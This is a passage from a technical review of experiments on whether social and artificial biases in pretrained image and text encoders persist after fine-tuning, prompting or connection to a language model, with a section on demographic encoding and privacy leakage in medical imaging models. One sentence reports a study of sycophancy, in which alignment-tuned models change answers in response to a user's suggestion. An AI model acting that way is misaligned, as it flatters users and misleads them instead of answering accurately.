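The averages conceal some variation. When phrases naming a group retrieved pictures, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.86 for White women.

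Ghate and colleagues emphasise an average correlation of 0.83 over 114 analyses. However, 42 of these are baseline checks that don't test for bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Average correlations in these checks were similar, between 0.76 and 0.94. Retrieval with these models therefore seems to produce high correlations whether or not the associations involve social groups.

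We should expect this correlation because both scores come from the same cosines. The model retrieves the sentences with the highest $\cos(x, t)$, and $s(x)$ uses 50 of the same cosines. Suppose a face has cosines of 0.26 with "kind", 0.25 with "happy", 0.21 with "rude" and 0.20 with "abusive". Its effect size is positive, and a search for the two closest words returns the two pleasant ones. Swapping the pleasant and unpleasant values reverses both results. The correlation is below 1 because the other words on the list can also take some of the 500 places.

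Each correlation also compares items within one model and usually within one group. For example, among faces of Black women, those with the most unpleasant associations tend to retrieve the most unpleasant words. This could be true even if Black and White women had the same average score. The models did associate Black women with unpleasantness most strongly of the six groups, but that finding is separate from the correlations. Three models are also too few to show whether choosing a less biased encoder would make retrieval fairer. The study's narrower practical lesson is that a zero-shot photo search uses the encoder without further training, so the associations measured in it can directly affect the results users see.

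Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found similar agreement in text-generating models with unchanged weights. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave each answer, and then by asking it multiple-choice questions. Across occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 in each of four models.

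The size of the bias could still change a great deal. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the prompts contained no examples, although the occupations kept nearly the same order. Llama 3 8B had an average gap of 48.7 points in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person, but only 7.3 points where the grammar allowed one answer.

### Ten CLIP models connected to a language model

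Further training gives an encoder's bias more opportunity to change. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) compared bias amplification before and after fine-tuning in the LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP model families. They concluded that amplification after fine-tuning was independent of amplification before it, partly because extra pretraining on gender-neutral captions had no consistent effect on amplification after fine-tuning. But they tested only a handful of models and fine-tuned most of them once.

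Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied more encoders. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with accuracies between 60% and 65%, so that large differences in general ability would not distort the comparison. They connected each one to Microsoft's language model Phi-3 through a small two-layer network. They froze both CLIP and Phi-3 and trained only this connector, first on image captions and then on questions and instructions about images, with the same data and settings for every system.

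They measured two kinds of bias before and after this training. The first was unequal performance, such as a model finding the right caption more often for pictures of men than for pictures of women. The second was association bias, which they measured in the encoders by ranking FairFace photographs by descriptions that don't mention a group, and in the finished systems by looking for stereotyped answers and captions.

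For unequal performance, they divided each group's score by the sum of all the groups' scores to get a share $p_a$, then compared the shares with equal ones:

$$\sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. If a model finds the right caption for 50% of men and 40% of women, the result is about 0.006. It would be the same with the two groups reversed, so this measure can't show which group a model favours. Ramos and colleagues therefore also checked whether the group that did better with the encoder did better with the finished system. They found no consistent pattern for gender or skin tone.

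Combining the measures and attributes gave 28 rank correlations, most of them weak and none significant at 0.05. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in the encoders and skin-tone bias in the downstream systems, was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the connectors made the encoders' representations more alike. Phi-3 was frozen, so each connector had to translate its encoder's vectors into a form that the same language model could use. To test this, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of photographs in a set of photographs of people, then compared the resulting lists between models. The average similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 for the connectors' outputs, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

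### Bias within clusters of images

An encoder's bias score also depends on the pictures used to measure it. Ramos and colleagues grouped photographs by the similarity of their vectors in all 29 CLIP models, and found five clusters that were largely consistent across the models. They ranked the models by bias within each cluster and compared these rankings with the ranking on the whole dataset.

| Cluster | Correlation with the overall ranking, gender | Correlation with the overall ranking, skin tone |
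|---|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | Not available |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs were significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias in the guitar cluster. Some of this disagreement could be noise, because clusters could have as few as 100 images, too few to measure a difference between men and women precisely. But if the rankings change with the subject of the photographs, an encoder's score on portraits may not predict the bias of a system that captions street scenes.

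### Does pretraining bias become irrelevant?

The correlations that Ramos and colleagues report are too imprecise to establish their conclusion that convergence makes pretraining bias largely irrelevant to downstream bias. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at 0.05. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would detect it only about 30% of the time. An observed correlation of zero would be compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.6. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with the usual 80% probability would take about 30 models, roughly the whole collection from which they chose ten, but using all of them would have brought back the differences in accuracy that they wanted to avoid.

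The correlation of 0.61 isn't good evidence of transfer either. If there were no real relationships, the smallest p-value in 28 independent tests would still be 0.06 or lower about 80% of the time. These tests aren't independent because they reuse the same models, but a result like this would still be unsurprising even if there were no real relationships.

The choice of encoders could also hide an effect. The models in the collection differ in architecture, dataset size and length of training, but its developers didn't design it to vary how they selected the data. A correlation detects only the effects of differences between encoders, so if all ten encoders learned a similar association between men and some occupation, and all ten systems inherited it, the correlation could still be zero.

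If ten systems describe female doctors as nurses equally often, they have converged but are still biased. The shared bias could come from Phi-3, from the captions and questions used to train the connectors, or from associations common to all the encoders. The results can't distinguish these sources. They suggest at most that replacing one of these encoders with another would change the bias little.

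The convergence figure itself may overstate how alike the models became. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average from each list, so two lists of large positive numbers can look almost identical even if their variations are unrelated. Suppose that the similarities between photographs average 0.8 in two models, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and that the models don't agree at all about which photographs are most alike. The cosine between their lists would still be

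$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.06^2} \approx 0.994$$

The convergence may still be real, but correlating the lists would test it better. Training several connectors for each encoder, with different random starting weights, would also help. If the systems' bias scores varied as much between runs with one encoder as between encoders, that would support the claim that the choice of encoder hardly matters.

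Even then, the claim would apply only to this way of adapting an encoder. Zero-shot retrieval uses CLIP's similarities directly, and a linear classifier has no frozen language model to push different encoders towards the same representation. Qwen3-VL's encoder, connector and language model were trained together, so the encoder's associations could change during training.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment yet. The closest test from 2026, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used language models and text without images. Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess people's social status from Chilean surnames, then to score applications that were identical except for the name. All eight gave surnames associated with the elite a higher average probability of high status than common surnames, by 6 to 62 percentage points, although the difference wasn't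 significant for one model. But the correlation between this association and favouritism in the decisions was only 0.20 ($p = 0.63$).

So even when a model's weights don't change, its associations may not match its decisions. The applications contained relevant evidence, which may have made the name less influential, much as clear grammar reduced the bias in Sivakumar and colleagues' experiment. With eight models, the true correlation could still be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

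The results for individual models are more informative. Before running the main experiment, Abdullah X defined a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations between elite and common surnames as practically negligible, then tested whether each model's difference fell within that margin. Five of the eight models met this criterion, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the strongest association. This is evidence that any favouritism in those five was small, which a non-significant result alone would not show.

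## Experiments that alter bias before or during fine-tuning

The bias of an encoder can correlate with that of a system built on it even if the encoder contributes nothing to the system's bias. Suppose an encoder learns from web pages on which most surgeons are men, and a developer fine-tunes it on online biographies in which most surgeons are also men. The system might recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones even if fine-tuning erased everything the encoder had learned about surgeons.

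Researchers can separate the two causes by changing the encoder and keeping the fine-tuning data the same. If $D(f, T)$ is the downstream bias after fine-tuning encoder $f$ on data $T$, the bias transfer from a more biased encoder $f_1$, compared with a less biased one $f_0$, is

$$D(f_1, T) - D(f_0, T)$$

Everything after pretraining is the same, so a difference that persists across training runs must come from the encoder. Researchers can also keep the encoder and change the data, which gives $D(f, T_1) - D(f, T_0)$. Either comparison isolates the effect of a bias only if the change affects nothing else. If an edit removes a bias but also damages the encoder's other features, the comparison can't separate the two effects.

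### Editing a text encoder

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested RoBERTa, a text encoder derived from BERT, on two tasks. The first was to predict occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each of 28 occupations, they divided the share of women whose occupation the classifier identified correctly by the same share for men. The second task was to detect toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", relative to harmless comments in general.

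RoBERTa's own bias was measured from the words it predicted in template sentences. Before any edits, this bias correlated with downstream bias at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms.

They then replaced RoBERTa's weights with random ones, which removes everything it learned in pretraining, and fine-tuned it on the same data. The disparities between occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new patterns. The biographies alone were evidently enough to produce them. The correlation for toxicity was 0.64. The median bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. These comparisons aren't very clean, because accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 80.4% on occupations and from 94.3% to 67.4% on toxicity.

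A more targeted edit, SentDebias, works like Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for word vectors, but it can subtract a word's components along several gender directions. The researchers also multiplied the amount subtracted by up to 50, and at 50 the components are reversed and 49 times as large. Even then, the disparities between occupations were almost the same size as in the unedited model and correlated with that model's disparities at 0.96. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

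Steed and colleagues also used regression to compare the encoder's bias with the imbalance in the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the prevalence of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women to men recognised. A large change in RoBERTa's bias, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio. For toxicity, 10% more toxic mentions of an identity term were associated with 6.3% more false positives, and an increase of one standard deviation in RoBERTa's negative associations with the term was associated with 3.7% more false positives.

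They conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the downstream bias, but the regression is correlational. When they balanced the numbers of men and women within each occupation, the disparities stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94), so the share of women can't be the main cause by itself. They point out that resampling leaves the text of the biographies unchanged, so women's biographies could still differ from men's in other ways.

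### Mitigation that partly survives

Upstream changes had more effect in an earlier experiment. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on one labelled dataset with a method for reducing bias. They then discarded the classifier and fine-tuned the encoder on other data without using any such method.

The first stage used two mitigation methods. One penalises the model if removing a group term such as "Muslim" changes its prediction a lot. The other uses an adversary like LAFTR's. The table compares the finished systems with systems that skipped the first stage and with systems that went through it without mitigation. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

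| First dataset → second dataset | Measure | No first stage | First stage, ordinary | First stage, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | Gaps in false hate-speech labels between group terms | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Stormfront → Gab | Same | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | Same | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Tweets → other tweets | Accuracy on African American English tweets (higher is better) | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
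| Biographies → pronouns | Gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The fairest baseline for mitigation here is ordinary first-stage training, which uses the same extra data, although Jin and colleagues mostly compare the last column with the first. Against that baseline, the benefit of mitigation clearly lasted through the second stage when both stages used Gab. When training moved between Gab and Stormfront, ordinary training on the first dataset accounted for at least 70% of the improvement, and the additional benefit from mitigation was smaller than the variation between runs. On the pronoun task, first-stage training increased the bias, and mitigation undid about half of the increase.

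For hate speech, mitigation during the final stage reduced the gaps more than upstream mitigation did, to 4.2 on Gab and 3.8 on Stormfront. But it also lowered F1, a measure of accuracy at detecting hate speech, from 49.6 to 43.4 on Gab, while upstream mitigation left it at 49.9. On the tweets, final-stage mitigation didn't help. Accuracy on African American English was 76.6% or 77.5%, depending on the method, compared with 78.8% without mitigation. Upstream mitigation could therefore be useful to a developer who has no group labels or needs to preserve accuracy.

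These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues because the two teams changed different things. SentDebias moves word vectors, a change that a new classifier can easily compensate for. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder to rely less on group terms in a task similar to the later one. They found that this also reduced the gradient of that reliance (the rate at which it changes as the weights change), so early fine-tuning steps barely changed the reliance.

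### Biases that the fine-tuning data leave alone

Fine-tuning can correct a bias only if the new data give the model a reason to change. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. For an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, one step of training changes the weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\left(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\right) x_i$$

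where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Every change is a multiple of some $x_i$, so the weights never move in a direction that is perpendicular to all the fine-tuning examples.

Suppose the inputs are ear shape, fur colour and the presence of a yellow square, and pretraining gave them weights of 1, 0.5 and 2. If no fine-tuning image contains a yellow square, the third input is always 0, so its weight stays at 2. The square can then cause mistakes only when the classifier is given an image that contains one.

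To test whether a bias learned in pretraining persists after a network is adapted to new data, Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and adapted it to other image datasets without squares. They then measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified picture changed the network's answer. The square misled these networks more often than it misled networks pretrained on clean images, even when it had appeared on only a small fraction of the dog pictures.

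The bias was weaker when they updated every layer than when they froze the encoder and trained only a final layer. They also tried adding the square to images of every class in the fine-tuning data, so that it no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias when all layers were trainable, but only reduced it when the encoder was frozen.

A yellow square is an artificial bias, so they repeated the test with gender and age. They pretrained one network to distinguish old faces from young ones, using 4,000 young women, 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women from CelebA. A second network trained on 2,500 faces from each group. They then fine-tuned both on 10,000 other faces, with each included gender split equally between young and old. The first network remained more sensitive to gender than the second, whether or not they froze the encoder, and even when half of the new faces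 were men.

Some biases in ordinary ImageNet encoders also persisted after fine-tuning. For example, pasting a tennis ball or a chain-link pattern onto CIFAR-10 images skewed the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet, but not those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a large fine-tuning dataset doesn't remove a bias if it contains nothing relevant to that bias.

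Similarly, when Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data in their toxicity experiment, RoBERTa's biases against the terms remained largely the same (a correlation of 0.93). Without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. RoBERTa even labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, which Steed and colleagues suspect it learned from pejorative uses of the word on the web. Although their results on occupations suggest that pretraining hardly matters, this experiment shows bias transfer quite clearly.

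### Changing the fine-tuning data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) tested how easily new data can override a bias. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to classify gender in CelebA, which gave it features that strongly encode gender. They pretrained three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all layers on 1,024 faces to detect each of 11 other attributes, and compared the false positive rates for women and men. They trained every model five times.

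The gender-trained network was more biased than the controls on four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) but not on the other seven. A regression linked inherited bias to attributes that correlate more strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data and to attributes that are harder to learn than gender. Both effects were significant, but the regression had only 22 observations and wide intervals.

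The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. For earrings, the gender-trained network became about as fair as a control after 512 images. For bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more closely linked to gender, it took about 4,096.

Wang and Russakovsky then adjusted the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, women were 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. They raised this share in the training images, by replacing some images or reweighting the existing ones, and left the test images unchanged. The table shows results for MoCo, a contrastive encoder. AUC means the same as AUROC.

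| Share of women among training faces with the attribute | AUC, new images | Gap in false positives, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

A modest change in the data removed two fifths of the gap without reducing accuracy. Adding new images helped more than reweighting, probably because reweighting reuses images of the same few women. For COCO photographs of chairs, the gap was much smaller to begin with, and raising the share of women from 20% to 40% cut it from 2.4 points to 0.2.

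These figures show that better fine-tuning data can reduce a system's bias, but not how much of the removed bias came from pretraining. The original fine-tuning data already linked the attribute to men, so even an unbiased encoder would have learned some of the association. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, we would have to compare a biased encoder with an unbiased one at each setting.

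They also studied encoders pretrained on too few images of a group or a kind of object. In the Dollar Street experiment, they fine-tuned networks on 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from the less diverse COCO. A network pretrained on GeoDE, which covers more of the world, reached 13.1% accuracy, and one pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4%. With 20% of the images from Dollar Street, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%. Using about 13 more Dollar Street images helped more than switching encoders, although the GeoDE network might have improved too with the same images. All these accuracies are very low, even though an answer counted as correct if it was among the top five.

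Balancing the data doesn't always work this well. It barely changed the occupation disparities in RoBERTa, and *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reports strong evidence of bias in RoBERTa-large even after fine-tuning on reweighted data for two language tasks. The researchers could directly alter the correlation in CelebA that caused the errors, but many words in text can carry the same association, so balancing one of them may leave the others in place.

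### Gender-neutral captions

Cabello and colleagues tried to reduce bias in models that combine images and text with one more pass of pretraining. They replaced words such as "woman" with "person" in a growing share of the captions, from 15% at the start to 100% at the end. They then fine-tuned LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP models on ordinary data for answering questions about images, matching images with captions, and judging whether a sentence describes a pair of images.

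Before fine-tuning, researchers hid the gendered words in captions and had the models fill them in. On COCO, training on gender-neutral captions moved the amplification score of an LXMERT model pretrained on 180,000 images from −0.036 to −0.001. A negative score means that a model weakens the associations in its data, so this training brought the model closer to reproducing them. The measure also accepts a neutral word as correct for anyone. The share of neutral answers rose from about 20% to 37%, which could improve a model's score without changing how it represents men and women.

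This change in amplification did not consistently carry over to the fine-tuned models. In searches with captions that didn't mention gender, all the models returned about twice as many images of men as of women. The image collection contained 345 images of men and 207 of women, so the results were only slightly more skewed than a random selection would be.

Cabello and colleagues report that accuracy gaps between images of men, women and people of unspecified gender shrank for most models on retrieval and on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. The paper says the VQAv2 gap fell by 4.5 points for the smaller LXMERT model, but it also lists LXMERT among the exceptions whose VQAv2 gap grew slightly, so its account is inconsistent.

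Their figures show some losses in performance, although they say the method causes none. For example, a second LXMERT model's accuracy at finding the right image fell from 54.4% to 50.2%. They ran one useful control, an extra pass with the original captions, and found that the longer training explained most of the first LXMERT model's gain in accuracy. It might also explain part of the narrower gaps.

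### Instruction tuning and prompts

Chatbot developers usually fine-tune a language model on instructions and example answers, a step called instruction tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues used WinoBias to compare two models before and after this step. The average gender gap fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B. The pattern across occupations stayed nearly the same, with before-and-after correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

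They also tried to counteract the bias with prompts. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, including the correlation between each occupation's bias before and after prompting.

| Prompt | Average gender gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to reduce bias | 27.8 points | 0.98 |
| Asks the model to explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0 points | 0.97 |
| 100 counter-stereotypical examples, mostly about the most biased occupations | 15.1 points | 0.91 |
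| States that most people in each occupation have the opposite of the usual gender | 9.3 points | −0.47 |
| Has the model answer with neutral placeholders first | 5.7 points | 0.69 |

The 100 examples almost halved the gap, although the correlation stayed above 0.9. The negative correlation in the fourth row means the prompt tended to reverse the stereotypes, which is a different bias. No method worked in every model. With placeholders, for instance, the correlation remained at 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. A forerunner of this study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), also found strong correlations when the model was prompted to be fair or biased.

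Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) directly compared the influence of pretraining and instruction data in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both models' instruction datasets, training each of the four combinations three times. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

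This evidence is causal, but it mostly concerns errors of reasoning, and stereotyping is just one of the 32 biases. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that their pretraining data caused the difference between them. A bias can be almost absent before instruction tuning. On one test of whether a model accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after tuning on its original instruction data, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

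Some biases seem to come mainly from training after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied answers that change in response to an irrelevant cue, such as a user's suggestion. In four of five model families, the number of answers the cue changed before alignment tuning was only 0.2–4% of the number it changed afterward.

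Results for social biases are more mixed. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites Thaler and colleagues, who found that later training increased the representation of women in occupations but did not eliminate stereotypes. It also cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. Instruction data may discourage openly biased answers without changing the associations behind subtler bias.

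### When fine-tuning preserves or overrides bias

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in what the researchers changed and what the new data contained.

| Encoder during adaptation | New data | Experiment | Did the pretrained bias persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No yellow squares | Salman and colleagues | Yes |
| Frozen | Squares in every class | Salman and colleagues | Partly |
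| Updated | No yellow squares | Salman and colleagues | Yes, but less |
| Updated | Squares in every class | Salman and colleagues | No |
| Frozen or updated | 10,000 faces, ages balanced within each gender | Salman and colleagues | Yes |
| Updated | 1,024 faces | Wang and Russakovsky | For 4 of 11 attributes |
| Updated | About 4,096 faces or more | Wang and Russakovsky | No, for the two attributes they tracked |
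| Updated | Most of 400,000 biographies | Steed and colleagues | Little sign of it |
| Updated | Comments without identity terms | Steed and colleagues | Yes |
| Updated | Ordinary data for a related task | Jin and colleagues | Some mitigation survived |
| Updated | Ordinary image and text tasks | Cabello and colleagues | No consistent effect on amplification |
| Unchanged | A prompt only | Sivakumar and colleagues | Usually |

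Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment but not the one on gender and age, where the bias persisted even with every layer trainable and more images than Wang and Russakovsky needed. The difference may come from the task. Salman and colleagues used the same task in both stages, so their encoder had already learned to use gender to judge age. Wang and Russakovsky's gender-trained encoder had learned to recognise gender but not to link it with earrings or bags under the eyes. Training settings could also matter, since Wang and Russakovsky tuned theirs, while Salman and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

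Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee that its bias, or lack of bias, will carry over. When Jin and colleagues froze their mitigated encoders, bias fell in one of three transfers and rose in the other two. Accuracy on African American English tweets dropped from 81% to 65%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a classifier on a frozen encoder has fewer features to use and so relies on simple cues. The CLIP encoders that Ramos and colleagues connected to a language model were also frozen, but the trained connector could still change how the system used their output.

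More fine-tuning data help when they include examples that contradict the bias. A few thousand faces were enough to counter a bias involving bags under the eyes, but 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were not enough to counter one involving tennis balls. If the new data contain the same correlation the encoder has learned, keeping it lowers the training loss, and more examples could strengthen it.

How hard a bias is to correct also depends on the kind of bias. A model may need only a few new examples to learn a missing kind of object, while an association with an occupation can depend on many features at once. Similarly, in the earlier CLIP experiments on the timing of balanced data, a short final phase corrected the general preference for one gender but not the links between gender and occupations. Because Wang and Russakovsky studied only false correlations and underrepresentation, they caution that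 stereotyped portrayals may transfer differently.

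## Medical imaging as a test case

Medicine gives a clearer test of encoder fairness than photo search does. A patient either has a collapsed lung or doesn't, and both kinds of mistake have known consequences. A false alarm leads to unnecessary examinations, while a missed illness, which researchers call underdiagnosis, can delay treatment. Many hospitals also record patients' age, sex and race, so researchers don't have to infer them from appearance.

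Disease prevalence also truly differs between groups. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studied tissue samples from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Patients aged 20 to 34 made up 10% of the breast cases but 30% of a cluster of cases typified by fibroadenoma, a benign tumour. Demographic parity would therefore be a poor goal, and medical studies mostly compare error rates.

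### Demographic information in medical encoders

*Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026) compared three encoders on X-rays of 15,000 patients from CheXpert. BiomedCLIP learned from scientific images and their captions, RAD-DINO learned from chest X-rays, and DINOv2 is a general-purpose image encoder. The table shows the AUROC (0.5 is chance) of linear probes that predicted each attribute from a patient's average vector.

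| Encoder | Age group | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert, which may have helped it. But the vectors from DINOv2, which is not a medical encoder, still revealed sex almost perfectly, so an encoder evidently doesn't need medical training to pick up these differences.

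Some of the demographic information in X-rays is hard for doctors to see. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a CLIP model further trained on X-rays and radiology reports. On 480 X-rays balanced by age, sex and race, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Three experienced radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, whereas the radiologists had no practice at the task.

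Microscope slides carry the same kind of information, though less of it. Chen, Verma and colleagues used 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients, covering 25 organs. They cut the slides into small tiles, used a frozen self-supervised encoder to turn each tile into a vector, and trained a network to combine the vectors. The average AUROC was 0.83 for predicting sex, 0.73 for age and 0.66 for race. For sex, the researchers left out organs such as the breast and prostate, and the AUROC ranged from 0.59 in the pancreas to 0.97 in the stomach.

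If men and women have different diseases, a probe could predict sex by recognising the disease. To check this, Chen, Verma and colleagues measured the AUROC among patients with similar written diagnoses. The average AUROC fell by about 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age, so the mix of diagnoses explains little of the result. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) likewise found that X-ray vectors still contained demographic information among patients with matched diagnoses.

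Other differences in care could still contribute. Race was easiest to predict from skin samples, with an AUROC of 0.79. Pigment is an obvious possible explanation, but Chen, Verma and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors biopsy psoriasis at different rates in different racial groups. The samples could therefore differ by race even if the disease looked the same in everyone.

### Encoding and privacy

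Askari and Golnari mainly asked whether patients whose demographics are easy to read from their vectors are also easier to identify as members of a classifier's training data. This matters for privacy because an attacker who identified a patient this way might learn, for instance, that they had attended a particular hospital.

They kept each encoder frozen and trained 200 diagnostic classifiers on its vectors, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. Every patient was therefore in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. For each X-ray, they scored how strongly each classifier favoured the correct labels, then compared the classifiers that had trained on that X-ray with those that had not:

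$$\theta = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{in}} - \mu_{\mathrm{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each set of classifiers, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $\theta$ of 0.5 means that an attacker can learn nothing from the scores. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $\theta$ is about 0.92, so an attacker could usually tell whether a classifier had trained on the X-ray.

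The next table gives the success of such an attack over all patients, on the same scale.

| Encoder | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The neural networks leaked much more than the linear classifiers without diagnosing better. Training RAD-DINO's network for 5 passes over the data instead of 30 reduced its leakage to 0.69 with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

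Within each encoder, demographic encoding did not predict which patients were vulnerable. Askari and Golnari calculated 72 correlations on CheXpert, covering different attributes, encoders, classifiers and training runs. None exceeded 0.035 in absolute value, and every 95% confidence interval lay between −0.1 and 0.1, the range they treated as equivalent to zero. The 72 tests reuse many of the same patients, so they are not independent. On a second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, six of 28 correlations fell outside the range. All six were negative, so patients whose age was easier to predict were slightly less vulnerable. Patients with many findings or unusual vectors were more vulnerable.

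The three encoders, however, rank in the same order on leakage as on demographic encoding. Two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six, so this could easily be chance. Richer vectors could also increase both. The correlations within encoders can't show which explanation is right, because an encoder could make all its patients more vulnerable without changing which of them are most at risk.

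Askari and Golnari also used LEACE to remove the demographic information that a linear probe could detect. Leakage from RAD-DINO's neural network hardly changed, from 0.907 to 0.913. This result is evidence against a direct causal link between demographic information and leakage, but a nonlinear probe could still identify sex with an AUROC of 0.994, so the test did not cover all demographic information.

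### Missed illness in chest X-rays

Whether encoding harms diagnosis is a separate question. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined a proprietary encoder using 127,118 CheXpert X-rays from 42,884 patients. Its developers had trained it by contrastive learning with labels for normal and abnormal X-rays, so it was not purely self-supervised. Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers on the encoder's frozen vectors and compared them with a conventional network trained on CheXpert.

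They measured performance by Youden's $J$, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, at a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. For the label "no finding", $J$ was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These differences are relative, so an 11% drop would take $J$ from 0.60 to about 0.53.

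Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to even out race, age and disease prevalence, so those differences are unlikely to explain the gaps. The conventional network had smaller gaps than the proprietary encoder, and the main directions of variation in its vectors differed less by sex and race. But the two models were also trained differently. The conventional network had adapted all its layers to CheXpert, while the proprietary encoder stayed frozen and had learned mostly from Indian X-rays. The comparison therefore doesn't show that demographic encoding caused the larger gaps.

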